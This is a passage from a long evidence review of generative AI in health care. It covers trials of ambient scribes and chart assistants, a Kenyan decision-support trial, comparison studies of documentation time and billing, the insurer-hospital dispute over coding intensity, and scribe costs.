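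### When a small sample is enough

Duke's small samples can still be reasonable for small groups, because a clinician who checks each output can catch failures that testing missed. If five people together run a prompt 50 times a week, it fails 10% of the time, and they catch four out of five failures, one bad output a week gets through. At the same rates, 400 would get through if the whole health system ran the prompt 20,000 times a week. Demanding 299 test cases from the first five users would also discourage them from sharing the prompt. Yeh and colleagues warn that restrictions on writing prompts push people to keep them in personal documents, where nobody can monitor them.

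This argument depends on clinicians checking the output and recognising errors, and Duke's dose mistakes were difficult to recognise. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reader has to search the chart for information missing from the output.

Duke's published framework is weakest at the last step, when a prompt can go from about 20 users to a health system with more than 8,000 eligible accounts. A rare error would do the most harm at this step, but the framework doesn't specify a larger number of test cases for it and relies on governance approval and automated checks after release. More random cases would help, but deliberately chosen difficult cases would probably help sooner. Thirty charts with tapering steroids, split tablets and recently changed doses would be more likely to expose the medication error than 30 ordinary ones.

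## Randomised trials: what the tools change when chance decides who gets them

A tool can pass every test before launch and still save no time. Comparing clinicians who chose to use it with those who didn't can mislead, because the two groups probably differed from the start. People who sign up for an ambient scribe may be furthest behind on their notes, or may like new software. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so in a large enough trial the groups differ on average only in whether they get it. US trials of scribes have found small time savings and clearer improvements in how clinicians say they feel. Other generative tools have had fewer trials, and the best evidence on patients' health comes from Kenya.

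### Two scribes against usual practice at UCLA

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025, and its main outcome was the time physicians spent on each note. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the researchers compared each physician's second month with the six months before the trial, which excluded the first weeks, when physicians were still learning to use the tools.

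| Outcome, compared with usual practice | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

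The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Nabla's interval for time excludes zero, while DAX's runs from a useful time saving to a small loss of time.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using the AI scribe Nabla reduced their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group, which had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 of the 41 seconds saved can be credited to Nabla. At that rate, a physician with 20 visits a day would save just under eight minutes a day.

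The evidence that Nabla is the better product is weak. In the preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the direct comparison favours Nabla by 7.8%, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%.

Physicians in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale). The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. These ratings reflect only the errors that physicians noticed.

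### Why low use shrinks the average

Physicians assigned DAX used it in 33.5% of their 24,696 visits, and those assigned Nabla used it in 29.5% of 23,653. The time results cover all of each group's notes, whether or not the physician used the scribe. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they then did.

Physicians chose which visits to use the scribe for, so counting only those visits could bias the comparison. If they used Nabla mainly for straightforward follow-ups, comparing those notes with all the notes in the control group would overstate the time Nabla saved, because notes for simple visits take less time anyway.

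Low use may have reduced Nabla's average saving. If Nabla made no difference to the visits where it was off, an average saving of 9.5% implies roughly 32% on the visits where it was on (9.5 ÷ 0.295), with an interval of 6% to 58%. Tripling use would not necessarily triple the saving, because physicians may already have picked the visits where a scribe helps most.

Physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla, so low use can't explain why DAX did worse. The same calculation for DAX gives a saving of only about 5% per recorded visit.

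A health system that pays for a licence per clinician gets the saving diluted by low use, so 9.5% is the more useful number for its budget. Although these physicians had joined a trial of scribes, they left them off in about two thirds of visits. Patient refusals explain little of this, because fewer than 10% of patients declined.

### UW Health gave everyone the scribe, in random order

At UW Health in Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues tested Abridge's scribe by randomly dividing 66 doctors and advanced practice providers into three waves of 22. A new wave got the scribe every six weeks, so everyone eventually had it. Cheng (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, describes the 24-week schedule. This design, known as a stepped wedge, lets researchers compare clinicians who have the tool with their own earlier weeks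 and with colleagues still waiting for it.

Work exhaustion and detachment from colleagues and patients fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). That interval just excludes zero, but the researchers called the rise non-significant, probably because a trial with two main outcomes needs a stricter threshold for each. The rise was also below the trial's standard for a meaningful improvement.

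Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes (10 to 33). UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gives the saving as 30 minutes. The 22 minutes is the safer figure, because 30 minutes matches a different result, a fall of 0.50 hours a day in work outside working hours, which was no longer significant once the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations.

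It is still nearly three times the UCLA estimate, and heavier use may be the main reason. The scribe produced 38% of the 71,487 notes written during the trial, but on a schedule like this, clinicians had access for only about half the total time. If they wrote notes at a steady rate, they used the scribe for roughly three quarters of notes once they had it. At that level of use, Nabla's apparent saving per recorded visit would be about 20 minutes over a 20-visit day. The two trials may therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, although the products and clinics differ, so the close match is partly luck.

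The evidence on note quality is weaker. On five-point scales, a sample of 7,966 AI-generated notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The sample contained no notes that clinicians had written themselves, so it can't show whether quality changed. It therefore doesn't support Consultant360's description of the time saving as coming "without loss of note quality".

### Do scribes reduce burnout or raise hopes?

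At UCLA, physicians with DAX reported about as much relief as physicians with Nabla, although DAX saved no detectable time. Perhaps a scribe helps mainly by letting a doctor listen without trying to remember everything for the note. If so, minutes per note would be a poor measure of its value.

But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe. Physicians who had volunteered in the hope of getting one may have rated their work more favourably when they did, and those in the control group may have been disappointed. A survey of people who knew their group doesn't justify the claim by Joel Gordon, UW Health's chief medical information officer, that a trial like his provides "indisputable data". The similar results at UCLA don't remove the problem, because that trial had the same weakness. Lukac and colleagues are more cautious and want larger trials at several centres to confirm their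 burnout findings.

A trial in which everyone has a scribe partly avoids this problem. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke try two products in random order. Satisfaction with workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with one product and by 1.91 with the other. The volunteers' hopes for the tools could have inflated both increases, but are less likely to explain the difference of 0.60 (0.32 to 0.90). The preferred product also saved 3.19 more minutes a day on notes. Burnout scores fell with both products, but the trial had no group without a scribe for comparison. Time spent on records after hours barely differed between the products, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the choice of volunteers and the timing of the study may have hidden an effect.

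*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a smaller crossover trial that compared DAX with Abridge in an emergency department. Of its 20 participants, 18 completed both phases.

### Duke's trial of its own chart assistant

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Scout, Duke's chart assistant, speeds up searching a record. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a task, such as preparing a cancer case for a specialists' meeting, and picked ten patients' charts for it. Between September and December 2025, twenty clinicians and other staff worked through the ten charts for their specialty. Each person used Scout for five charts and the EHR alone for the other five, and chance decided which came first. Because everyone worked both ways, a few fast workers couldn't skew the comparison.

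With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including time spent waiting for its answer. This was a saving of 37.6% (ratio 0.624, 95% interval 0.565 to 0.689). Participants rated the work 8.74 points less demanding on a 100-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their own performance when they used Scout, although the graders' scores did not indicate that they had performed worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident in facts they find themselves.

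For quality, the trial asked only whether Scout made the work noticeably worse. The researchers decided in advance that an average loss of up to half a point on a ten-point scale would be acceptable, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. This is a non-inferiority test, and Scout passed it for all three measures:

| Quality, 0 to 10 | Difference with Scout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
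| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

The gain in completeness is encouraging, but an average can obscure rare, severe errors. The data are consistent with a true loss of 0.20 points in accuracy, which could result from just one answer in 45 falling from 9 to 0.

The manual check of 187 claims also offers limited reassurance. It found no fabricated content, but it covered only five of Scout's outputs, and reviewers judged six of the claims unsupported. Some of the six relied on outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong category, and two were true but lacked a proper citation. An AI judge had flagged all six, along with 11 supported claims, so about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

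The team that built Scout also ran the trial. Graders did not know which answers came from Scout, which limits favouritism. However, the physician who designed each task was its only grader, and all seven tasks involved the kind of searching and summarising that Scout was built for.

The tasks in the trial were exercises, although Yeh and colleagues later described it as evidence of shorter "real-world" task times. Participants could not know the patients beforehand, whereas a doctor who has treated someone for ten years needs less time to search the chart, so Scout would probably save that doctor less time. Gao and colleagues expect it to save more time on long jobs such as filling in registry forms, where there is more searching to avoid. Both could be right, and a trial during ordinary clinics would show which effect is larger.

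### Discharge summaries and draft replies

Checking a draft can take as long as writing the document. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised 21 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital in Japan, 17 of whom completed the study. Each wrote a discharge summary and a shorter referral letter for six simulated eye patients, either from scratch or by editing an AI draft.

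With AI drafts, doctors spent 59 seconds less on summaries (95% interval from 151 less to 32 more) and 53 seconds longer on referrals (from 7 less to 113 more). Neither difference was statistically significant. A referral took under three minutes to write by hand, which left little time to save. The doctors had also just written a summary for the same patient, so those working by hand already knew the case, while those using AI had to check a second draft.

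Edited drafts scored better than handwritten documents in most areas of quality, and unedited drafts scored worst. The AI was a small, fast model from early 2025, so a current one might need less editing. The hospital's eye department had helped develop the tool.

A small pilot at a Stanford Health Care unit found that AI-written discharge summaries were safe and that errors were rare. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), physicians reported much less burnout, but they saved only a modest amount of time compared with the effort they felt they had saved.

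Better evidence may come from a randomised trial listed in Veeva's *the accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*. The trial is due to include 786 patients, and its researchers will also check whether clinicians keep using the tool after the randomised phase, which the scribe trials leave out. Syfrah lists another discharge-summary study, meant to prepare for a full trial of effects on care, as withdrawn.

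No comparable randomised trial appears to have tested AI-drafted replies to patients in live care. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The AI drafts were also generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

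### Patients' health: a trial in Kenya

Helping doctors finish their notes sooner doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial in Kenya as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read what they typed into the record system and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 used the same system without GPT-4o.

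The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

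The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another supplied 401 and 1,088. If failure was more common at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, but they excluded 254 visits in which patients may have been recorded in the wrong group. This is a small departure from intention-to-treat, and similar numbers were excluded from each group.

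Reviewers rated the AI group's notes as better, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis. Part of that gain may come from text the AI wrote, since officers could copy its suggestions into the note. Prescribing for fever did not detectably change.

Officers also often failed to act on good advice. Among 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed it in only 20% of cases, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified. As with the scribes, partial use could have diluted the effect, even though this tool appeared automatically.

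The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. The results may also not carry over to US doctors, who have more training than the trial's clinicians and can consult a specialist more easily.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials and other studies, includes a trial with written cases that hints at how LLMs might affect US-style practice. The 50 doctors in it scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning with an LLM and 74% without. The review also includes a trial of predictive AI that did reduce deaths. The tool warned doctors when a patient's heart tracing suggested a high risk of dying, and 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control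 group. Its effect is much easier to detect than that of an assistant commenting on every complaint in a clinic, because it gave one kind of warning about one outcome.

### Routine use, cost and rare harm

UCLA recruited its physicians through referrals from leaders and departmental emails. Many clinicians would never have volunteered, like those at Vanderbilt who had access to an AI scribe but never tried it. According to UCLA's *AI Scribe Patient Experience Study* (2025), the protocol for a follow-up, participants also needed an Apple mobile device and had to give up any human scribe for the trial. Use would probably be lower in a launch to everyone than in the trial, at least without extra support.

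Two months is also too short to measure whether physicians keep using a scribe. They might use it more as they learn which visits suit it, or drop it once the novelty fades. UW Health has since expanded its scribe to about 800 clinicians, which shows that its leaders were convinced but not how often the clinicians use it.

These time savings don't directly save money. Eight minutes a day is rarely enough for another appointment, and a doctor who goes home eight minutes earlier saves the health system nothing that month. The model in Kenya cost about four cents per patient, but that excludes the staff who built and supported the tool. If scribes keep doctors from quitting, the savings could be much larger, but measuring that would take years and many more doctors.

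The follow-up at UCLA will compare patients' ratings of how well their doctors communicated. It has 749 surveys from 36,235 eligible visits, and the results do not appear to be out yet. The analysis excludes visits in languages other than English because UCLA had not validated the scribes' translation, so it can't show how the tools affect patients in those visits.

Serious harm is harder still to measure. UCLA's physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild safety event. If scribes caused serious harm once in 50,000 visits, a trial of that size would have roughly a 74% chance of including no cases, while a health system that used scribes in a million visits a year would average 20 cases annually.

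Health systems that already launch tools in waves could learn more by choosing the order at random. UW Health has published its trial methods for others to use. In its trial, the last wave waited about 18 weeks for the tool. A year's wait would give a fairer test of whether the benefits last, but it would be hard to ask that of clinicians who can see their colleagues using the tool.

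## Comparison studies: time, visits, burnout and billing after adoption

The randomised trials of AI scribes enrolled at most a few hundred volunteers and followed them for a few months. Comparison studies cover thousands of clinicians in ordinary work, but most of those clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and researchers have to allow for that. The largest study finds a saving of about 15 minutes per clinic day and slightly more revenue. Insurers and hospitals are now arguing about where such extra revenue comes from.

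### One formula and the assumption behind it

A simple before-and-after comparison credits the scribe with everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new note template. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among clinicians who did not get the tool:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, applied this method to 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. Their unadjusted averages make a convenient example:

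| Hours spent on notes per eight scheduled hours | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.68 | 2.57 | −0.11 |
| Non-adopters | 2.55 | 2.66 | +0.11 |

The estimated effect is −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes less.

The calculation assumes that without the scribe, adopters' time would have changed by as much as non-adopters' time did, though the two groups can start at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. It matters a lot here because half of the 13 minutes comes from non-adopters getting slower. If adopters' time would have stayed level without the scribe, the tool saved them less than seven minutes.

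Rotenstein and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the groups in the months before adoption. Most of the monthly differences were too small to distinguish from zero, which is reassuring but can't rule out a change that coincided with adoption. For example, if a doctor requested a scribe in the same month that she decided to write shorter notes, the estimated effect of the scribe would include the effect of that decision.

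### Five academic centres

The study's main estimates come from a fuller model, which compares each clinician with their own earlier months and adjusts for the calendar month. For the time measures, it also adjusts for the number of visits. The estimated reduction in time spent on notes is 16.0 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10%. The rough calculation above probably gives a smaller figure because its "after" period begins when the first clinician at a health system got access, and so includes months when many adopters still had no scribe.

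Total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7), so clinicians seem to have used some of the time they saved elsewhere in the record, perhaps on checking drafts or answering messages. EHR work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant, but the fall was significant in analyses that left out either Mass General Brigham or UC Davis, or that used a different statistical method.

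Adopters also had 0.49 more visits a week than the model would otherwise predict (0.17 to 0.81). In the unadjusted averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, but by less among adopters (from 28.2 to 26.8) than among non-adopters (from 26.3 to 24.5).

| Adopters, compared with non-adopters | EHR time (minutes) | Time on notes (minutes) | Visits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.4 | −16.0 | +0.49 |
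| Primary care | −25.0 | −26.9 | +0.18 |
| Medical specialties | −9.9 | −12.5 | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | −2.8 | −7.0 | +0.37 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −21.3 | −27.3 | +1.02 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | −9.1 | −9.8 | +0.20 |

Primary care clinicians saved the most time of the three specialty groups but had no detectable increase in visits, so saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more visits. The estimated drop in surgeons' total EHR time is too uncertain to rule out no change.

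In TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, Rotenstein says that clinicians who use a scribe more get a greater benefit from it. The table fits this, but it doesn't show that persuading occasional users to record more visits would save them 27 minutes too. Clinicians whose drafts need little editing have a good reason to keep using the scribe, so large savings may lead to frequent use as well as result from it. Frequent users also had more to gain. Before adoption, they spent 2.85 hours on notes per eight scheduled hours, against 2.61 for the other adopters, and they saw more patients.

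Residents (doctors in training) are an extreme case. In the model, the 37 who adopted a scribe spent an estimated 94 fewer minutes on notes. But they started at 6.19 hours, compared with 4.96 for other residents, and ended at 4.94. Scribes may have helped the slowest writers, or residents may have signed up during unusually heavy months that would have ended anyway.

The published share of frequent users, 32%, is probably too low because it treats 452 adopters without usage data as infrequent users. Among adopters with usage data, 43% used the scribe in at least half of their visits.

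The study includes three commercial products and, like the UCLA trial, counts everyone who received access, whether or not they used it. But clinicians at four of the five health systems opted in, and the most reliable estimates cover only the first five months after adoption. About three quarters of the non-adopters worked at Mass General Brigham. Leaving that system out did not reduce the estimated savings in note time and total EHR time, so a local change there is unlikely to explain the savings.

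### Burnout surveys

Surveys suggest a much larger change in how clinicians feel than one would expect from these minutes. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* reports that the share of users with burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points after 84 days. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the share reporting good wellbeing related to documentation rose by 30.7 points after 60 days.

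Only 22% of the 873 pilot users at Mass General Brigham answered the last survey, and 11% of the 557 at Emory did, or about 61 people. The researchers say the results probably reflect more enthusiastic users. If burnout fell by 21.2 points among the 22% who replied and did not change among the rest, the fall across all 873 would be less than five points. The actual fall could be larger, but the responses aren't enough to tell.

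*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports a survey of clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. Of the 451 clinicians enrolled, 272 completed both questionnaires. Among the 263 in the analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The clinicians were volunteers and the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the scribe's effect from that of novelty or a quieter month.

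Clinicians in that survey also reported spending 0.90 fewer hours on notes outside working hours. EHR logs in the five-centre study showed no clear change in after-hours work of any kind. The two studies differed in their clinicians, products and measures, but logs are more reliable than self-reports when their time estimates differ.

Rebecca Mishuris was a senior author on both the Mass General Brigham survey and the five-centre study. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, she says the time savings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout. Rotenstein, who sees patients herself, told TechTarget that she values being able to listen without worrying about missing a detail. The randomised trials also found that clinicians felt better, so some improvement is more credible than it would be from these surveys alone.

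### Draft replies to patients

The evidence on AI-drafted replies is more limited. In an early pilot, clinicians felt less burdened but spent no less time on messages. That pilot ran before 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest because the language models have changed.

A draft reply can save typing but adds reading, since clinicians have to read even the drafts they discard. Comparing messages answered with and without a draft would be misleading, because people probably keep drafts for the easy questions. A fair comparison would measure the total time a clinic's staff spend on messages before and after launch, alongside similar clinics without the tool. It should include both nurses and doctors, since a draft may only move work from one to the other.

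### More patients or higher bills?

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study revenue at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It covers 1.2 million outpatient visits with 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. UCSF is also one of the five centres above, so the two studies partly overlap.

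Medicare assigns each service a number of relative value units, which determine its payment. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than expected (0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits (0.05 to 1.56). Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims. Holmgren and colleagues value the extra units at $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. They appear to assume 52 working weeks, so a physician who takes six weeks off would bring in about $2,700 extra.

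According to UCSF's press release, units rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%. Roughly half of the extra revenue therefore came from more visits and half from higher billing per visit. Holmgren and colleagues don't know whether the higher billing reflects more care, more accurate codes or upcoding (billing for more than the patient's condition or treatment justifies).

The result on denials doesn't settle this, because an insurer that doubts a bill can pay it at a lower level (downcoding) instead of refusing it, and the study doesn't report downcoded claims separately. Its data also end in April 2025. That October, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many expensive visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025).

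### The dispute between insurers and hospitals

A longer note can bring in more money under the billing rules. Insurers usually pay for a clinic visit by level, from 1 to 5, based on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time. For a hospital stay, they often pay a set price based on the main problem, plus more if the record lists certain complications or other illnesses. A scribe can capture details that support a higher visit level, and separate coding software can search the chart for additional diagnoses.

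Insurers and providers both seem to accept that AI scribes raise billed complexity, or "coding intensity". Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers agree on this in private. They disagree about whether the old bills were too low or the new ones are too high.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, argues that many billing codes are too high. Its data partner examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others.

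Choosing the fastest-growing hospitals guarantees a large difference in growth between them and the rest. Those hospitals also started below the others, so some of their growth could come from recording diagnoses they used to leave out. But they finished well above the others, so catching up can't explain all of their growth unless the other hospitals still undercode.

Wennberg and colleagues then examined anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. Where the diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. They interpret this as coding patients as sicker without treating them more. But transfusion was never the usual treatment for this diagnosis. Across all hospitals in 2022, 6.8% of maternity admissions had the code and 1.0% had a transfusion. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, written for billing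 specialists, notes that hospitals often record this anaemia after caesarean sections. The much smaller rise in transfusions suggests that most of the added cases were mild, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses were false.

An insurer's audit provides better evidence. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The insurer had its own obstetrician review cases there, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. That is a serious problem at that system, but the insurer chose it because it was an outlier, so the result is weak evidence about typical hospitals.

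The analysis also did not measure which hospitals used AI. It links the rise to AI through timing, surveys and vendors' press releases. The federation BCBSA nevertheless put the national cost of AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) gives the period as three years and cites a hospital-side expert who attributes the rise to better documentation.

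In September 2026 the federation published a second estimate, of $942 million in added costs for its member plans between 2023 and 2025. About 70% came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can find from a single laboratory value (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, the federation's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that some of the change might reflect correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026). Companies that sell the tools say the tools correct years of incomplete documentation (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026).

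The American Hospital Association (AHA) rejected the second analysis as lacking context and published a blog post in reply on 5 October, according to AHA's *Fact sheet details why use of AI alleviates burden for providers*. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from August, argues more fully that hospital patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that coding rules have changed. A standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The AHA also accuses insurers of exaggerating how sick their own members are when the government pays them.

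Sicker patients can't plausibly explain an eightfold increase in one diagnosis at a single system within two years when the rate at other hospitals in the same market barely moved, though they could explain a gradual rise at most hospitals. The accusation about insurers' own coding may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether hospitals' bills are accurate.

Trilliant Health, a market research company, studied outpatient billing at six health systems that had adopted scribes. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The study can't show how much of the increase came from scribes, because it had no comparison group and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, before scribes were common. The company's earlier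 work had also found level 4 visits rising in physician offices generally.

Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems to conspire. But overbilling would occur across these systems without a conspiracy if software suggested slightly generous codes and busy doctors accepted them.

The UCSF study is the most useful of these for judging the effect of scribes, because it recorded who had one and compared them with colleagues who didn't. It suggests that billing rises by about 0.04 units per visit with a scribe, but it can't show whether the extra billing is justified.

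### What data would decide it

The comparison studies lack a measure of what each visit should have cost. A health system could record a sample of visits, with consent, and randomly choose the ones in which the doctor receives the scribe's draft. Coders who don't know which visits had a draft would then choose the correct billing level from the recording and the chart. They would need the chart because a doctor may consider old test results without mentioning them.

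Suppose the coders decide that 50 of every 100 visits should be billed at level 4 or 5, and that doctors without the scribe bill 42 at those levels. If doctors with the scribe bill exactly those 50, the hospitals' explanation is correct. If they bill 58, both sides are partly right, because the scribe has corrected eight underbilled visits and added eight overbilled ones. Claims data alone would show only the total increase of 16.

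Trilliant Health argues that insurers could already audit bills against scribe recordings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. A health system that wants to use them as evidence may therefore have to arrange storage before launch, which brings privacy risks.

To study hospital stays, researchers would need the date each hospital switched on its coding software and a random sample of charts from before and after. Clinicians could then check each added diagnosis against laboratory results and treatment. Hospitals and vendors have the dates, and insurers have the claims, so neither side can do this well alone.

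### Does a scribe pay for itself?

Skila, a technology news site, gives a price of $99 to $299 per provider per month, or $1,188 to $3,588 a year. The five-centre study estimated $167 a month in extra visit revenue per adopter, or about $2,008 a year, and the UCSF study estimated $3,044.

| Extra revenue per year | After a $99 monthly licence | After a $299 monthly licence |
|---|---|---|
| $2,008 (five centres) | +$820 | −$1,580 |
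| $3,044 (UCSF) | +$1,856 | −$544 |

Whether the scribe pays for itself therefore depends on its price. The 95% interval for the five-centre estimate, $87 to $248 a month, covers most of the price range, so it is uncertain whether many health systems would gain or lose money. These figures also leave out training, IT support and the cost of seeing extra patients. They are far below the $13,000 a year per clinician that one vendor advertises, according to Wennberg and colleagues.

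Insurers could shrink the return further. If they cancelled the part of UCSF's gain that came from higher billing per visit, about $1,500 a year would remain, enough to cover only the cheaper licences. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond with audits, downcoding and lower base rates. Lower rates would also hurt clinics that never bought a scribe. Competition may make scribes cheaper. Doximity already offers clinicians a free one, although it does not connect directly to the EHR.

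Whether the health system assigns a dollar value to clinicians' time matters more than any of these assumptions. A clinician who works four eight-hour clinic days a week for 46 weeks and saves 13.4 minutes each day would save 41 hours a year. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that time is worth $4,100, more than the most expensive licence even with no extra revenue. If the system values the time at zero because the clinician's salary stays the same, the only return is the uncertain cash return in the table.

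Neither study measured whether scribes keep clinicians from leaving. If replacing a physician cost $500,000 (also an invented figure), preventing one departure a year among 200 users would save $2,500 per user, slightly more than a licence costs at the middle of the price range.

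## Usage logs and deployment reports from single health systems

The comparison studies mostly report averages, which combine clinicians who use a tool for most of their work with others who have almost stopped using it. Usage logs can separate the two groups because they record who opened the tool, when, and what they asked. The most detailed published accounts cover two chart assistants, Stanford's ChatEHR and Duke's Scout. At both health systems, thousands of people had access and a much smaller group kept using the tool, but the two teams counted that group differently.

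### Stanford's first chatbot couldn't see the chart

Stanford gave its staff a general chatbot before it gave them a chart assistant. SecureGPT, which opened in January 2024, is a website where staff can use language models on patient data inside Stanford's secure cloud. It had no connection to the EHR, so a doctor who wanted a summary of five years of notes had to copy them from the record and paste them into the site.

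Shah and colleagues think this copying discouraged people from using SecureGPT for long records, and early usage figures fit that explanation. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* covers 25,173 interactions by 3,913 users between December 2023 and May 2024, about six per user. The most common task was writing for professional communication (23.9%), which needs little information from a patient's chart. In ChatEHR, summaries and record review made up 58% of questions, partly because ChatEHR opens only inside a patient's chart.

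Connecting a model to live patient records took a lot of work, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). The developers began with a reporting database that updated overnight, so it lacked lab results from the same day. They then added a live feed of messages from other hospital systems, but the two sources were hard to reconcile. Finally, they switched to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, which also needed significant engineering before it was fast and complete enough.

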